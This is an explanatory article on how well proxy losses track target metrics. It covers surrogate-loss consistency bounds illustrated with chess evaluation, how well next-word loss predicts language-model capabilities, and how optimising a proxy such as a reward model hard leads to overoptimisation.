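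On a board where the network picks correctly, its excess error is zero and its excess loss is zero or more. So on every board, the excess loss is at least ψ of the excess error. For the common losses, ψ curves upwards or is a straight line, so the average of ψ over many boards is at least ψ of the average. For example, if two equally common boards have excess errors of 0 and 0.4, the average of the squares is 0.08 and the square of the average is only 0.04. This gives the bound for the whole dataset:

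ψ(excess error rate) ≤ excess surrogate loss

Bartlett and colleagues also proved that no tighter bound of this form holds for all data. For log loss, the worst case is a network that is slightly wrong on nearly even boards. If players win 60% of the time and the network forecasts just under 0.50, its excess log loss is 0.02, but its excess error rate is 0.20.

The bound is consistent with the hardness results for minimising the error rate. It ensures that a small excess surrogate loss gives a small excess error rate, but it doesn't guarantee that training can make the excess loss small.

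Developers also can't usually calculate the cap, because they don't know the lowest achievable loss. For example, an average log loss of 0.61 is the lowest achievable if every board is a 70–30 case, but all of it is excess if a perfect model could predict every result with certainty.

### Which losses are consistent

Bartlett and colleagues found that keeping a surrogate loss at or above the 0-1 loss is not enough to guarantee that lowering the surrogate lowers the true error.

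Their examples use the margin, m, which is the classifier's score if the board was won and minus the score if it was lost. The classifier is right when m is positive. One example uses a loss of e^(−m) for positive margins and e^(−2m) for all others. This loss is always above the 0-1 loss and falls steadily as the margin grows, but it has a sharp corner at zero. The corner makes 0 the score with the lowest average loss for any board with a chance of winning between 1/3 and 2/3. A model that minimises this loss would give the same score to a board players win 40% of the time and one they win 60% of the time.

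Bartlett and colleagues proved that a convex loss (one whose graph never bends downward) is consistent if its graph has no corner at a margin of zero and slopes downward there. Under these conditions, when a board is won more often than lost, moving its score slightly above zero lowers the average loss. Log loss and most other commonly used losses meet both conditions.

### How much the choice of loss matters

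Consistent losses differ in how tightly they cap the error rate. Bartlett and colleagues derived ψ for several of them. The table gives the largest possible excess error rate for two values of the excess loss.

| Loss | Formula | ψ(t) | Cap at excess 0.02 | Cap at excess 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | t | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Squared | (1 − m)² | t² | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 1 − √(1 − t²) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
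| Log | ln(1 + e^(−m)) | about t²/2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

With hinge loss, halving the excess loss halves the cap. With the others, halving the cap takes a quarter of the excess loss.

The exact caps depend on the units. If squared loss compares a forecast between 0 and 1 with a label of 0 or 1, every loss is a quarter as large as in the table, so an excess of 0.02 gives a cap of 0.28. The cap still grows as the square root of the excess. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2021) proves that every consistent loss made of straight pieces has a cap proportional to its excess, while losses with enough curvature have a square-root cap. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proves that the square root is exact for the smooth losses that developers normally use, including log loss with many classes.

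Hinge loss has the best cap, but it is harder to minimise because its slope changes suddenly. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) compares typical rates for convex problems. After T training steps, the excess of a smooth loss can shrink to about 1/T, while that of hinge loss shrinks to about 1/√T. After 10,000 steps, ignoring constant factors, the smooth loss has an excess of 1/10,000, which the square root turns into a cap of 1/100. Hinge loss has an excess of 1/100 and the same cap, so its advantage disappears.

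Mohri and Zhong designed a loss that avoids this trade-off. It is a straight line for margins between −1 and 1, with a curve joined smoothly at each end. On a board where the wrong pick has an excess error of t, moving the score from 0 to 1 on the correct side lowers the average loss by t. A wrong pick therefore leaves the average loss at least t above its minimum, as with hinge loss. Because the joins are smooth, the faster training rate still applies. In a test on small photographs with some wrong labels, the new loss beat log loss by 2.6%. This is evidence that the new loss works well with bad labels, which is a separate advantage from the tighter cap.

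Hinge loss would also be a poor choice for a chess program's evaluation function. Its best score is 1 for every board that is won more often than lost, so a board won 70% of the time and one won 95% of the time get the same score, and the program can't choose between them. With log loss, their best scores are 0.85 and 2.94. Mohri and Zhong's loss also ranks them correctly, with best scores of 1.85 and 3.94 if its curved ends come from log loss.

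Draws cause another problem for hinge loss. Zhong's doctoral thesis, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), shows that there is no useful bound for a well-known version of hinge loss for three or more classes, which compares the right class's score with the highest of the other scores. Suppose a board is won 40% of the time, drawn 35% and lost 25%. If all three scores are equal, the average loss is 1. Raising the score for a win by 1 makes the loss 0 when the game is won and 2 when it isn't, for an average of 1.2. Minimising this loss therefore leaves the three outcomes tied, whereas minimising log loss would still give a win the highest score.

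The square root is also a worst case that requires many nearly even boards. Suppose every board is at least as clear as 70–30, so t is never below 0.4. For log loss, each wrong pick then adds at least 0.08 of excess loss for every 0.4 of excess error. Zhong shows that under a condition like this, the cap on excess error becomes proportional to the excess loss. An excess log loss of 0.02 would cap the excess error rate at about 0.10 instead of 0.20, and 0.005 would cap it at about 0.02 instead of 0.10. Chess doesn't meet the condition, since many opening positions are close to even.

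### When the model is too simple

The classical bound assumes that the model can represent any function, so it can give each board its best score without affecting the others. A linear classifier can't do this, because changing a weight to improve one board's score also changes the scores of other boards.

*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) uses four groups of points to show how much true error can remain after minimizing a surrogate loss. Here is a chess version with 100 boards. In ten of them, the player who was far ahead lost, perhaps by running out of time.

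| White's lead in pawns | Result for White | Boards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | won | 45 |
| −1 | lost | 45 |
| 10 | lost | 5 |
| −10 | won | 5 |

Suppose the classifier's score is w times the lead. Any positive w predicts that the player who is ahead will win, which is wrong for 10 boards. Any negative w predicts the opposite, which is wrong for 90. But the average hinge loss is 1.01 when w is 0.1, 1 when w is 0, and reaches its minimum of 0.99 when w is −0.1. Minimising hinge loss therefore gives an error rate of 90%, although any positive w would give 10%.

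The ten unusual boards have so much influence because their leads are ten times as large, so a small positive w makes their losses grow quickly. Log loss also favours a negative w on these boards, and adding a constant to the score doesn't help. Ben-David and colleagues proved that for any convex loss, however low the error rate of the best line, there is a dataset on which minimising the loss gives a line that is almost always wrong. In this example, a more flexible model that could score leads of 1 and 10 separately would make no errors.

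Convex losses do better when a good line also separates most of the examples by a clear distance. Suppose the features are scaled so that no input is longer than 1, and the size of the weights is at most B. Let ν be the share of examples for which the best line has a margin below 1. Ben-David and colleagues proved that the line with the lowest hinge loss has an error rate of at most (B + 1)ν. If B is 9 and ν is 1%, this bound is 10%. When the hinge bound is below 100%, no convex loss can guarantee an error rate less than half of it. The worst-case error grows with the square of B for squared hinge loss and exponentially with B for exponential loss. For log loss and large B, their lower bound on the worst-case error grows at about the same rate as for hinge loss.

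In the chess example, scaling the leads so that the largest is 1 turns a one-pawn lead into 0.1. Boards with that lead then need a weight of 10 to have a margin of 1. With B = 10 and ν = 10%, the cap is 110%, so it guarantees nothing.

Even random wrong labels can cause the same kind of failure. Ben-David and colleagues discuss a 2008 result by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio, who studied boosting, a method that combines many simple classifiers into one. They took data that boosting could learn perfectly and made a random share of the labels wrong. For any share, however small, they could construct a dataset on which boosting with a convex loss then did no better than guessing. This worst-case result doesn't imply that a few wrong labels ruin training on typical data.

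Long and Servedio later found that a loss can be useful without being consistent in the classical sense. Their 2013 result, as Mao and colleagues describe it, includes cases where minimising a consistent loss leaves a fixed amount of error, while minimising an inconsistent one brings the error close to zero. The model in these cases is restricted, so the best loss for a model that can represent any function may not be the best for a simpler one.

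### The extra term for restricted models

H-consistency bounds apply to a particular type of model, such as linear classifiers or networks of a certain size. H stands for the set of functions that the model can represent. These bounds compare a model with the best one in H instead of the best possible one:

excess error rate within H + error gap ≤ Γ(excess loss within H + loss gap)

Γ is a function that depends on the loss. For hinge loss and linear classifiers with no limit on their size, Γ(x) = x.

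The two extra terms are called minimizability gaps. Each is the lowest average loss that a single model in H can achieve over all inputs, minus the average loss if the best model in H could be chosen separately for each input.

In the chess example, the lowest average hinge loss for a single linear classifier is 0.99. If each lead could have its own classifier, the average would be 0, so the loss gap is 0.99. For the error rate, the two averages are 0.10 and 0, so the error gap is 0.10. The classifier that minimises hinge loss has an excess loss of 0 within H, but its error rate is 0.80 above the best line's. The bound is therefore

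0.80 + 0.10 ≤ 0 + 0.99

The inequality is true, but it permits the failure because the loss gap is so large. Zhong writes that "we cannot hope to estimate or minimize" this gap, because it depends on the type of model and the unknown distribution of the data. Even when training brings a linear model's loss close to its minimum, the developer doesn't know whether the error rate is close to its own minimum.

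The gap is zero if H contains a function with the lowest possible loss, and the bound then reduces to the classical one. The gap is never larger than the extra loss caused by restricting the model to H, and it can be smaller. This is a reason to expect surrogate losses to be more reliable with large, flexible networks than with simple models.

Limits on the size of the scores can also weaken the bound. Zhong considers linear classifiers whose constant term can't exceed a value B. When every feature is zero, the score equals this constant, so if B is 0.5, it can't reach the score of 1 needed for zero hinge loss. Ignoring the gaps, an excess hinge loss of 0.02 then limits the excess error rate to 0.04 instead of 0.02. The thesis gives similar results for networks with one hidden layer.

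Mao and colleagues argue that developers should choose between the usual smooth losses by comparing their gaps, since these losses all have a square-root bound. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) extends the approach to classifiers that can decline to answer or pass a case to an expert.

### Metrics other than the error rate

A surrogate that is consistent for the error rate may not be consistent for another metric, such as the F-measure, which is a ratio of counts. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) shows how to replace such a ratio with an ordinary average.

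Minimising 1 − F means minimising

(false alarms + misses) / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

If λ is the lowest value this ratio can reach, minimising the ratio is equivalent to minimising the numerator minus λ times the denominator. Suppose the best possible F is 0.8, so λ is 0.2. Each false alarm or miss then adds 0.8 to this difference, and each hit subtracts 0.4. A spam filter with accurate probabilities should flag a message when its chance of being spam is above 0.4. Because each example now contributes its own amount to the total, developers can use a surrogate with an H-consistency bound. They don't know λ in advance, so they have to search for it.

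A common alternative is to train on log loss, then choose the threshold that gives the best F-measure or the lowest cost. This works if the model can represent the true probabilities. Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025), in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, constructed a case where it fails for linear models. The data has two features, x₁ and x₂. If a false alarm costs nine times as much as a miss, the best rule is to flag an example when x₁ is more than about 1.1 times x₂, so the boundary is a sloping line. But the linear model with the lowest log loss uses only x₁, so its boundary is vertical. Changing the threshold moves it sideways but can't tilt it. A hinge loss that weights the two kinds of error by their costs finds the sloping line. The paper also reports signs of this difference on standard classification datasets,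 mainly with very simple models.

Ranking is harder to guarantee than classification. Pu and colleagues proved that even a perfect error rate guarantees nothing about the order of items on the same side of the threshold. A classifier could forecast 0.9 for a board with a true chance of 0.6 and 0.6 for one with a true chance of 0.9. It would make the right pick on both but rank them wrongly. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) found that guarantees for log loss and exponential loss carry over from classification to ranking items of two classes, while those for hinge loss don't. This fits the fact that a classifier trained with hinge loss can give the same score to a board with a 70% chance and one with a 95% chance.

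Two ranking metrics can also disagree. AUC is the chance that a random relevant item ranks above a random irrelevant one, and NDCG gives more weight to the top of the list. If a search engine puts the only relevant page second in a list with 1,000 irrelevant pages, AUC is 0.999 but NDCG is only 0.63. Pu and colleagues showed that the largest loss of NDCG for a given loss of AUC grows at least in proportion to the length of the list, while the largest loss of AUC for a given loss of NDCG grows only logarithmically.

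They also trained recommenders on a set of film ratings with three kinds of loss:

| Training loss | AUC | NDCG for the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss on single items | 0.9047 | 0.2140 |
| Loss on pairs of items | 0.9212 | 0.2349 |
| Loss on whole lists | 0.9207 | 0.2434 |

The loss on pairs gave the highest AUC by a tiny margin, but the loss on whole lists gave a clearly higher NDCG.

For some ranking metrics, no convex surrogate is consistent. In a 2012 paper cited by Pu and colleagues, Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari proved this for average precision and expected reciprocal rank, two metrics common in web search.

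An example shows why convexity can be a problem. Suppose 55% of people who search for "jaguar" want the car and 45% want the animal. Pages A and B are about the car, and page C is about the animal. The metric is 1 divided by the position of the first page that a person wants, averaged over everyone. The order A, C, B scores 0.55 + 0.45/2 = 0.775, and so does B, C, A. Putting C last scores 0.70 and putting it first scores 0.725, so the best orders put C in the middle.

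Now suppose a convex loss treats A and B alike. If a set of scores for the three pages minimises the loss, so does the same set with A's and B's scores swapped. Because the loss is convex, the average of the two sets minimises it too. But A and B are tied in that average, so C can't be between them. Minimising the loss therefore doesn't guarantee the best order.

### From accurate values to good moves

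A chess program needs its forecasts to lead to good moves. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) bounds how much a player can lose by acting on inaccurate estimates. The proof assumes that the player always chooses the action with the highest estimated value, that every estimate is within e of the value under the best possible play, and that a reward one turn later counts g times as much, where the discount g is below 1.

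On a single turn, the player may overrate the chosen action's outcome by e and underrate the best one's by e. The choice can therefore be worse by up to 2e, or 2ge after the discount. The same can happen on the next turn, when it counts g times as much, and on every turn after that. The total is

2ge + 2g²e + 2g³e + … = 2ge / (1 − g)

Suppose e is 0.01 on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If g is 0.9, the player loses at most 0.18 compared with perfect play. If g is 0.99, the limit is 1.98, which rules out almost nothing on a scale 2 wide. For a network that values moves instead of boards, the limit is 2e/(1 − g), according to the course notes *Upper bounds on policy loss*. When g is 0.99, this limit is 2.00, the full width of the scale.

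Chess normally has no discount, since a win on move 60 is worth as much as a win on move 20. Without a discount, the formula has no finite value. But a game has a limited number of moves, and Mastin and Jaillet (2012) note that similar bounds exist for undiscounted tasks of fixed length. By the same reasoning, an error of up to 0.02 on each of 40 moves could lower the expected result by 0.80, from a certain win to little better than a draw. Heger (1996), in *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks*, extended the analysis to tasks in which the player prepares for the worst outcome, as in a game against a perfect opponent.

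Discounting future rewards heavily makes the bound smaller but can also remove the incentive to win. Singh and Yee warn that when reaching a goal is all that matters, a small loss of discounted reward may still mean failure. With g at 0.9, a checkmate 50 moves away is worth only 0.005, so a program that never delivered it would lose almost no discounted reward.

A real program usually does much better than the worst case, which would require its errors to favour the wrong move on every turn. Still, the bound shows that tiny errors in the values cannot make play arbitrarily bad, a fear that Singh and Yee describe.

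The bounds on log loss can't be used to find the e in Singh and Yee's result, because they limit an average over many boards, while e is the largest error on any board. Suppose a network's forecasts are perfect on 99% of boards, but it forecasts a 14% chance of winning on the other 1%, which are always won. Its excess log loss is only 0.02, but its largest error is 86 percentage points.

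## Does lower next-word error make language models more capable?

Among language models trained on the same text, those that predict the next word better usually do better on other tasks too. This correlation is weaker among models trained on different text, and further training can eliminate it.

### A label at every word

A language model takes text as input and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. During pretraining, the main stage of training, the surrogate loss is the log loss on the token that actually comes next. Almost every word in a text therefore serves as a label. In "Water boils at 100 degrees", "boils" is the label for the input "Water", "at" is the label for "Water boils", and so on. A book of 100,000 words contains about 100,000 labels, and nobody has to add them by hand. Developers now train on trillions of tokens.

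The target metric might be the share of questions that a model answers usefully and correctly. Like a chess program's win rate, it has no useful gradient and is slow to measure. A person who takes two minutes to judge each answer can judge only 30 an hour. Where a computer can check the answers, as in much of maths and programming, developers also train on correctness. They start from a pretrained model because an untrained one would almost never get anything right.

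Next-word loss is a less direct measure of capability than a board classifier's loss. The classifier predicts who won, which is close to what a chess program needs to choose a move, while a language model predicts what people wrote, whether or not it is true. If many web pages repeat a myth, giving the myth a high probability lowers the loss but makes the model's answers worse.

The loss is also an average over all tokens, and most of them have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the result of a calculation. A model that raises its probability for those tokens from 1% to 99% has learned to calculate, but its average loss falls by only about 0.0005.

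### Fifty correct words in a row

Suppose an answer is correct only if all 50 of its words are right, and the model gets each word right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is then p⁵⁰. The log losses in the table assume that the model also assigns probability p to the right word.

| Accuracy per word | Log loss per word | Average wrong words in 50 | Fully correct answers |
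|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.105 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 0.051 | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 98% | 0.020 | 1 | 36.4% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.5 | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.05 | 95.1% |

Halving the loss from 0.105 to 0.051 adds about 7 percentage points to the share of correct answers, while halving it from 0.020 to 0.010 adds 24 percentage points. In a series of models with steadily falling loss, the share of correct answers stays near zero at first and then rises sharply.

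A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model that answers 0.5% of questions correctly on average has about a 60% chance of getting none right on a 100-question test, so it will often seem to lack the ability altogether.

Real errors are not independent. If a model with 90% accuracy per word made all its errors in one answer out of ten, the other nine would be perfect. Many questions also have more than one good answer. The table shows how smooth improvement in the proxy can produce a sudden gain in the target, but it can't be used to predict a real model's score.

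### The dispute over sudden gains

By 2022, researchers had noticed that some abilities seemed to appear only in large models. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, and notes that such abilities are hard to predict by extrapolating from small models.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of metric creates most of these jumps, as the 50-word table illustrates. They tested four of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. The share of exactly correct answers rose suddenly with model size when the answers had four or five digits. When the researchers instead counted the wrong symbols in the same answers, the improvement was smooth.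 A larger set of test questions showed that even the smallest model did better than chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined abilities that others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of the cases used one of two metrics: whether the answer matched exactly, or whether the model's top choice among several options was right. Both metrics score an answer as either right or wrong.

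Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replied with evidence that some jumps remain when the metric changes. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, their models scored about 25%, the level of random guessing, until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about nine equally likely tokens. The probability that the models gave to the correct option can change by any small amount, but it also started to rise at about that loss. The threshold was nearly the same for a Chinese exam and two sets of maths problems.

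Chance in training can also decide whether a gain looks sudden. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models on addition with different random seeds (the numbers that set the starting parameters and the order of the examples). At many model sizes, the models fell into two groups, one good at adding longer numbers and one bad at it. With only one run at each size, the same task could therefore show a smooth gain or a jump, depending on the seeds. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, finds that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others.

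A jump in the share of fully correct answers matters to someone who needs the whole answer to be right, even if the choice of metric explains the jump. A model that is right 60% of the time is useful in ways that one that is right 0.5% of the time isn't. The explanation by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo mainly affects forecasting, because developers may be able to predict the jump if errors per word fall smoothly.

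### Models trained on the same text

Du and colleagues also provided some of the best early evidence that loss predicts ability. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints on 12 tasks. The rank correlation between loss and score, which is −1 if every fall in loss comes with a rise in score, was −0.996 for a set of general-knowledge questions. The correlation was weakest, at −0.80, for MMLU, where scores stayed flat for a long time.

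High correlations are expected within a single run, since the loss falls and most scores rise as training continues. The three models also followed the same curve, which is more impressive. A small model with a loss of 2.0 did about as well as a large one with the same loss, although the small one needed more text to get there. Another 28 models, each trained from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens, mostly fell on the same curves.

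In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar link in chess. They wrote out human games as text and trained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next token, with no labels for who won. They then trained the models on puzzles, with a reward for each one solved. Models with a lower loss on new human games solved more puzzles after this training. The rank correlation was 0.93 in magnitude after a little puzzle training and 0.99 after a lot. Loss predicted puzzle performance less well before the rewards began. Checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained mostly on mathematical text showed the same pattern on maths problems.

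Loss can track ability even across models trained in different ways. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several ways to stretch a limited supply of text, at several model sizes, and found that average accuracy on five tasks followed a single curve when plotted against loss. On harder tasks, such as maths problems, the models scored close to chance, so the paper used their loss on the correct answer instead. The results on those harder tasks show only that one kind of loss predicts another.

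In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call this link the "perplexity-capability correspondence" (perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss). They credit a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues with showing that it holds across changes in model size, design and how text is split into tokens, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. They rely on the correspondence to compare model designs with little compute, and suggest that research on choosing data probably needs other methods.

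Models trained on the same data sometimes differ in capability even when their loss is almost the same. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial text for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss, then trained models to fill in missing words until the loss was close to that minimum. Among models with almost the same loss, larger ones did better on later tasks than smaller ones, and models kept improving on those tasks after their loss had stopped falling. When they deliberately trained a model to do badly on the later tasks while keeping its loss low, it did worse than a normally trained model with the same loss.

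Language models with equal loss can differ in how well they learn other tasks, because the loss depends only on the probabilities a model outputs, while later training builds on the calculations inside it. A model could in principle store the correct probabilities in a giant table, which would give it the lowest possible loss but little that is useful for another task. In a study that compared models with equal loss, those whose loss rose least when their parameters were changed slightly did best on other tasks. The study used artificial text much simpler than real text, and models trained on real text were still far from the lowest possible loss, so the effect may have mattered less in practice.

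### Why task scores are harder to predict than loss

A multiple-choice score depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose two models give these probabilities to the four answers to a question. Each model's probabilities add up to less than 1 because the model could also continue with other text.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Most tempting wrong option | 0.01 | 0.06 |
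| Each of the other two | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Log loss on the correct option | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Correct option's share of the four | 50% | 33% |
| Answer | right | wrong |

The large model has learned what kind of text might follow the question, so it gives all four options a higher probability than a smaller model does. Its loss on the correct option is lower, but the probability of the tempting wrong option has risen even more, and the model picks it.

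Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how much this matters with five families of models and 12 sets of questions (*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, 2024). For each question, they calculated how strongly the models' scores correlated with the computation used to train them. When the score was the log probability of the correct answer, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions in a school science test. The share of questions above that level fell to about 40% when the score was the correct option's share of the probability, as in the table, and fell further with right-or-wrong scoring. A continuous metric is therefore not enough to make progress predictable if it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

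Scores averaged over many questions are steadier than scores on single questions, but they can still be irregular. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed a simple curve as the loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores jumped, got worse, rose and then fell, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend.

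The 39% figure may not apply to other sets of models or tasks. Scores on one test of common-sense questions followed an irregular curve in the earlier study but a regular one in another group's experiments, which used more answer options. Another test seemed to show no trend in the second group's results because the models' losses were too similar to reveal one. Lourie, Hu and Cho also set a stricter standard than Du and colleagues did, because a score can improve every time the loss falls without following a curve simple enough to extrapolate.

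### Different training text

To compare the losses of models trained on different text, developers have to choose a common text to measure them on, and that choice can change the result. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another collection of web data, on a test of answering questions in a conversation. The RedPajama models scored higher than C4 models with the same loss on C4 text, but lower than C4 models with the same loss on computer code.

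A likely reason is that a model's loss on code partly reflects how much code it was trained on, which may have little to do with conversation. A model trained on more code could have a lower loss on code and still be worse at answering questions.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) studied a much more varied group of 18 models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They ranked the models by their loss on ordinary web text and by their scores on six hard tests of maths, science, programming and general knowledge. The average rank correlation between the two was only 0.36, where 1 means the same order. The models had also received different kinds of further training, which can change both the loss and the scores, so differences in pretraining data can't explain the whole mismatch.

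The researchers then had the models process worked solutions to the test problems, written by stronger AI models, and recorded 80 statistics about their predictions. One was how often the solution's next token was among the five tokens a model considered most probable. A ranking method that learned from scores on other tests how to combine these statistics reached a correlation of 0.81. A weighted loss on such solutions reached only 0.33, so using relevant text was not enough by itself.

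Patel and colleagues found that a single statistic worked well for choosing training data. Using published models trained on 25 collections of text, they tried to predict which collections would produce the best models with 1 billion parameters. The best statistic, measured on models with only 4 million parameters, put more than 85% of the pairs of collections in the right order. Testing small models directly on the tasks took about 10,000 times as much computation to match that accuracy.

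They also tried to predict one model's final scores from the first 6% of its training. Across ten tasks, predictions from the loss had a typical error of 5.9 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for predictions from their statistics. The loss gave the better prediction on three of the ten, so a more specific proxy isn't always an improvement. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts task scores from a model's losses on individual tokens, because two models with the same average loss can be good at different parts of the text.

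### After further training

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as instructions with good responses. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that such training can shift task scores substantially without any change in the amount of computation used for pretraining.

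Longer pretraining can even make the fine-tuned model worse. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving as it trained on more text. But after fine-tuning on instructions, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a science test. A model with 7 billion parameters did not decline in this way up to 3 trillion tokens, so the problem may depend on how much text a model is trained on relative to its size.

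Springer and colleagues traced the decline to the models' growing sensitivity to changes in their parameters. When they added the same amount of random noise to the parameters of small models, the ones with longer pretraining lost more of what they had learned. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters. Suppose longer pretraining lowers a model's loss on ordinary text from 3.0 to 2.9, but raises the amount that fine-tuning adds to that loss from 0.1 to 0.3. The loss after fine-tuning is then 3.2 instead of 3.1.

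Part of the cause may be the size of the training steps, η. Developers usually shrink η towards the end of pretraining, which helps the loss settle at a lower value. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) found in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that shrinking η also makes the loss more sensitive to small changes in the parameters, so the model forgets more during fine-tuning. Shrinking η can therefore improve the proxy but make the finished model worse.

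Fine-tuned models can also improve while the pretrained model seems stuck. *No Second Run* (SII and Xinxu AI, 2026) describes the training of a model with 30 billion parameters on 11.8 trillion tokens. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, its average score on a set of tests stayed near 61. But when the developers fine-tuned checkpoints from that period, their scores on another set of tests rose from 65.3 to 66.8. The rank correlation between scores before and after fine-tuning was 0.80 for 13 checkpoints from earlier in the run and 0.44 for 10 later ones. The developers fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, so some of the disagreement may be noise. These were test scores rather than losses, so even testing a pretrained model directly can be a poor guide to how well it will do after fine-tuning.

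### Where the loss is most useful

Next-word loss is most useful for comparing versions of one model that learn from the same data, because it can reveal differences too small for a task test to detect. A test with 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points when a model gets half of them right, so a real gain of one point could easily go unnoticed. Developers can average the loss over as many tokens as they want, and it can show progress on tasks that a small model can't yet do at all.

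A short trial of the later stage is a better guide for choosing a data mix or a checkpoint to fine-tune. The trial in *No Second Run* used 6.3 billion tokens per pass, about 0.05% of the text in the full pretraining run.

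## What goes wrong when a proxy is optimised hard?

Optimising a proxy hard favours candidates that the proxy overrates, so the proxy score can keep improving after the target metric has stopped improving or started getting worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

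A correlation between a proxy and a goal describes how well they agree across an ordinary set of models. A developer who keeps only the model with the highest proxy score has picked an unusual one, so the correlation may not be a good guide to how well that model meets the goal.

### Picking the best of 100

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate networks and keeps the one with the best proxy score. Suppose also that the proxy and the goal are both normally distributed (a bell curve) and have a correlation of 0.73, as accuracy and Elo rating did in Swart's chess experiments. On average, the chosen network will be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy, but only 0.73 × 2.5 = 1.8 above it on the goal, compared with 2.5 if the developer had used a perfect measure.

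We can explain the rest by treating each proxy score as the goal plus an independent error. If the goal has a standard deviation of 1, a correlation of 0.73 means the errors have a standard deviation of 0.94. The errors average zero across all the candidates, but the winner's proxy score averages 3.4 in these units, with 1.8 from the goal and 1.6 from error. A developer who took the proxy score at face value would expect almost twice the real gain.

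Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If the goal and the errors are independent and normal, the share of the winner's lead that is real is

variance of goal / (variance of goal + variance of error)

In this example, 53% of the proxy's gain is real, which is the square of the correlation between the proxy and the true measure. That share doesn't depend on the number of candidates, so a harder search always improves the true measure, though by less than it improves the proxy.

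### When rare errors are very large

The result changes completely if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Suppose that every error is at least 1 and that the chance of an error above z is 1/z³. Then one error in 1,000 is above 10, and one in a million is above 100. The correlation between proxy and goal is 0.76, slightly higher than before.

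| Candidates | Gain with a perfect measure | Gain with normal errors | Gain with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

With ten candidates, the two proxies are about equally useful. With 10,000, the largest error in the proxy that fails is typically above 20, while nearly all the candidates are within 4 standard deviations of the mean on the goal. The error therefore determines which candidate scores highest on that proxy, and the winner is close to average on the goal. The developer could not have foreseen this from correlations measured on ordinary candidates, because the proxy that failed had the higher correlation.

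Developers who train a language model to get a high score usually try to limit this problem by penalising large changes in the model's behaviour. They measure the change by the KL divergence, which is the average of

ln(new probability of the output / old probability of the output)

over the outputs of the new policy. It is 0 if nothing has changed. If a model always gives an answer that it used to give once in 10,000 times, the divergence is ln(10,000), or 9.2.

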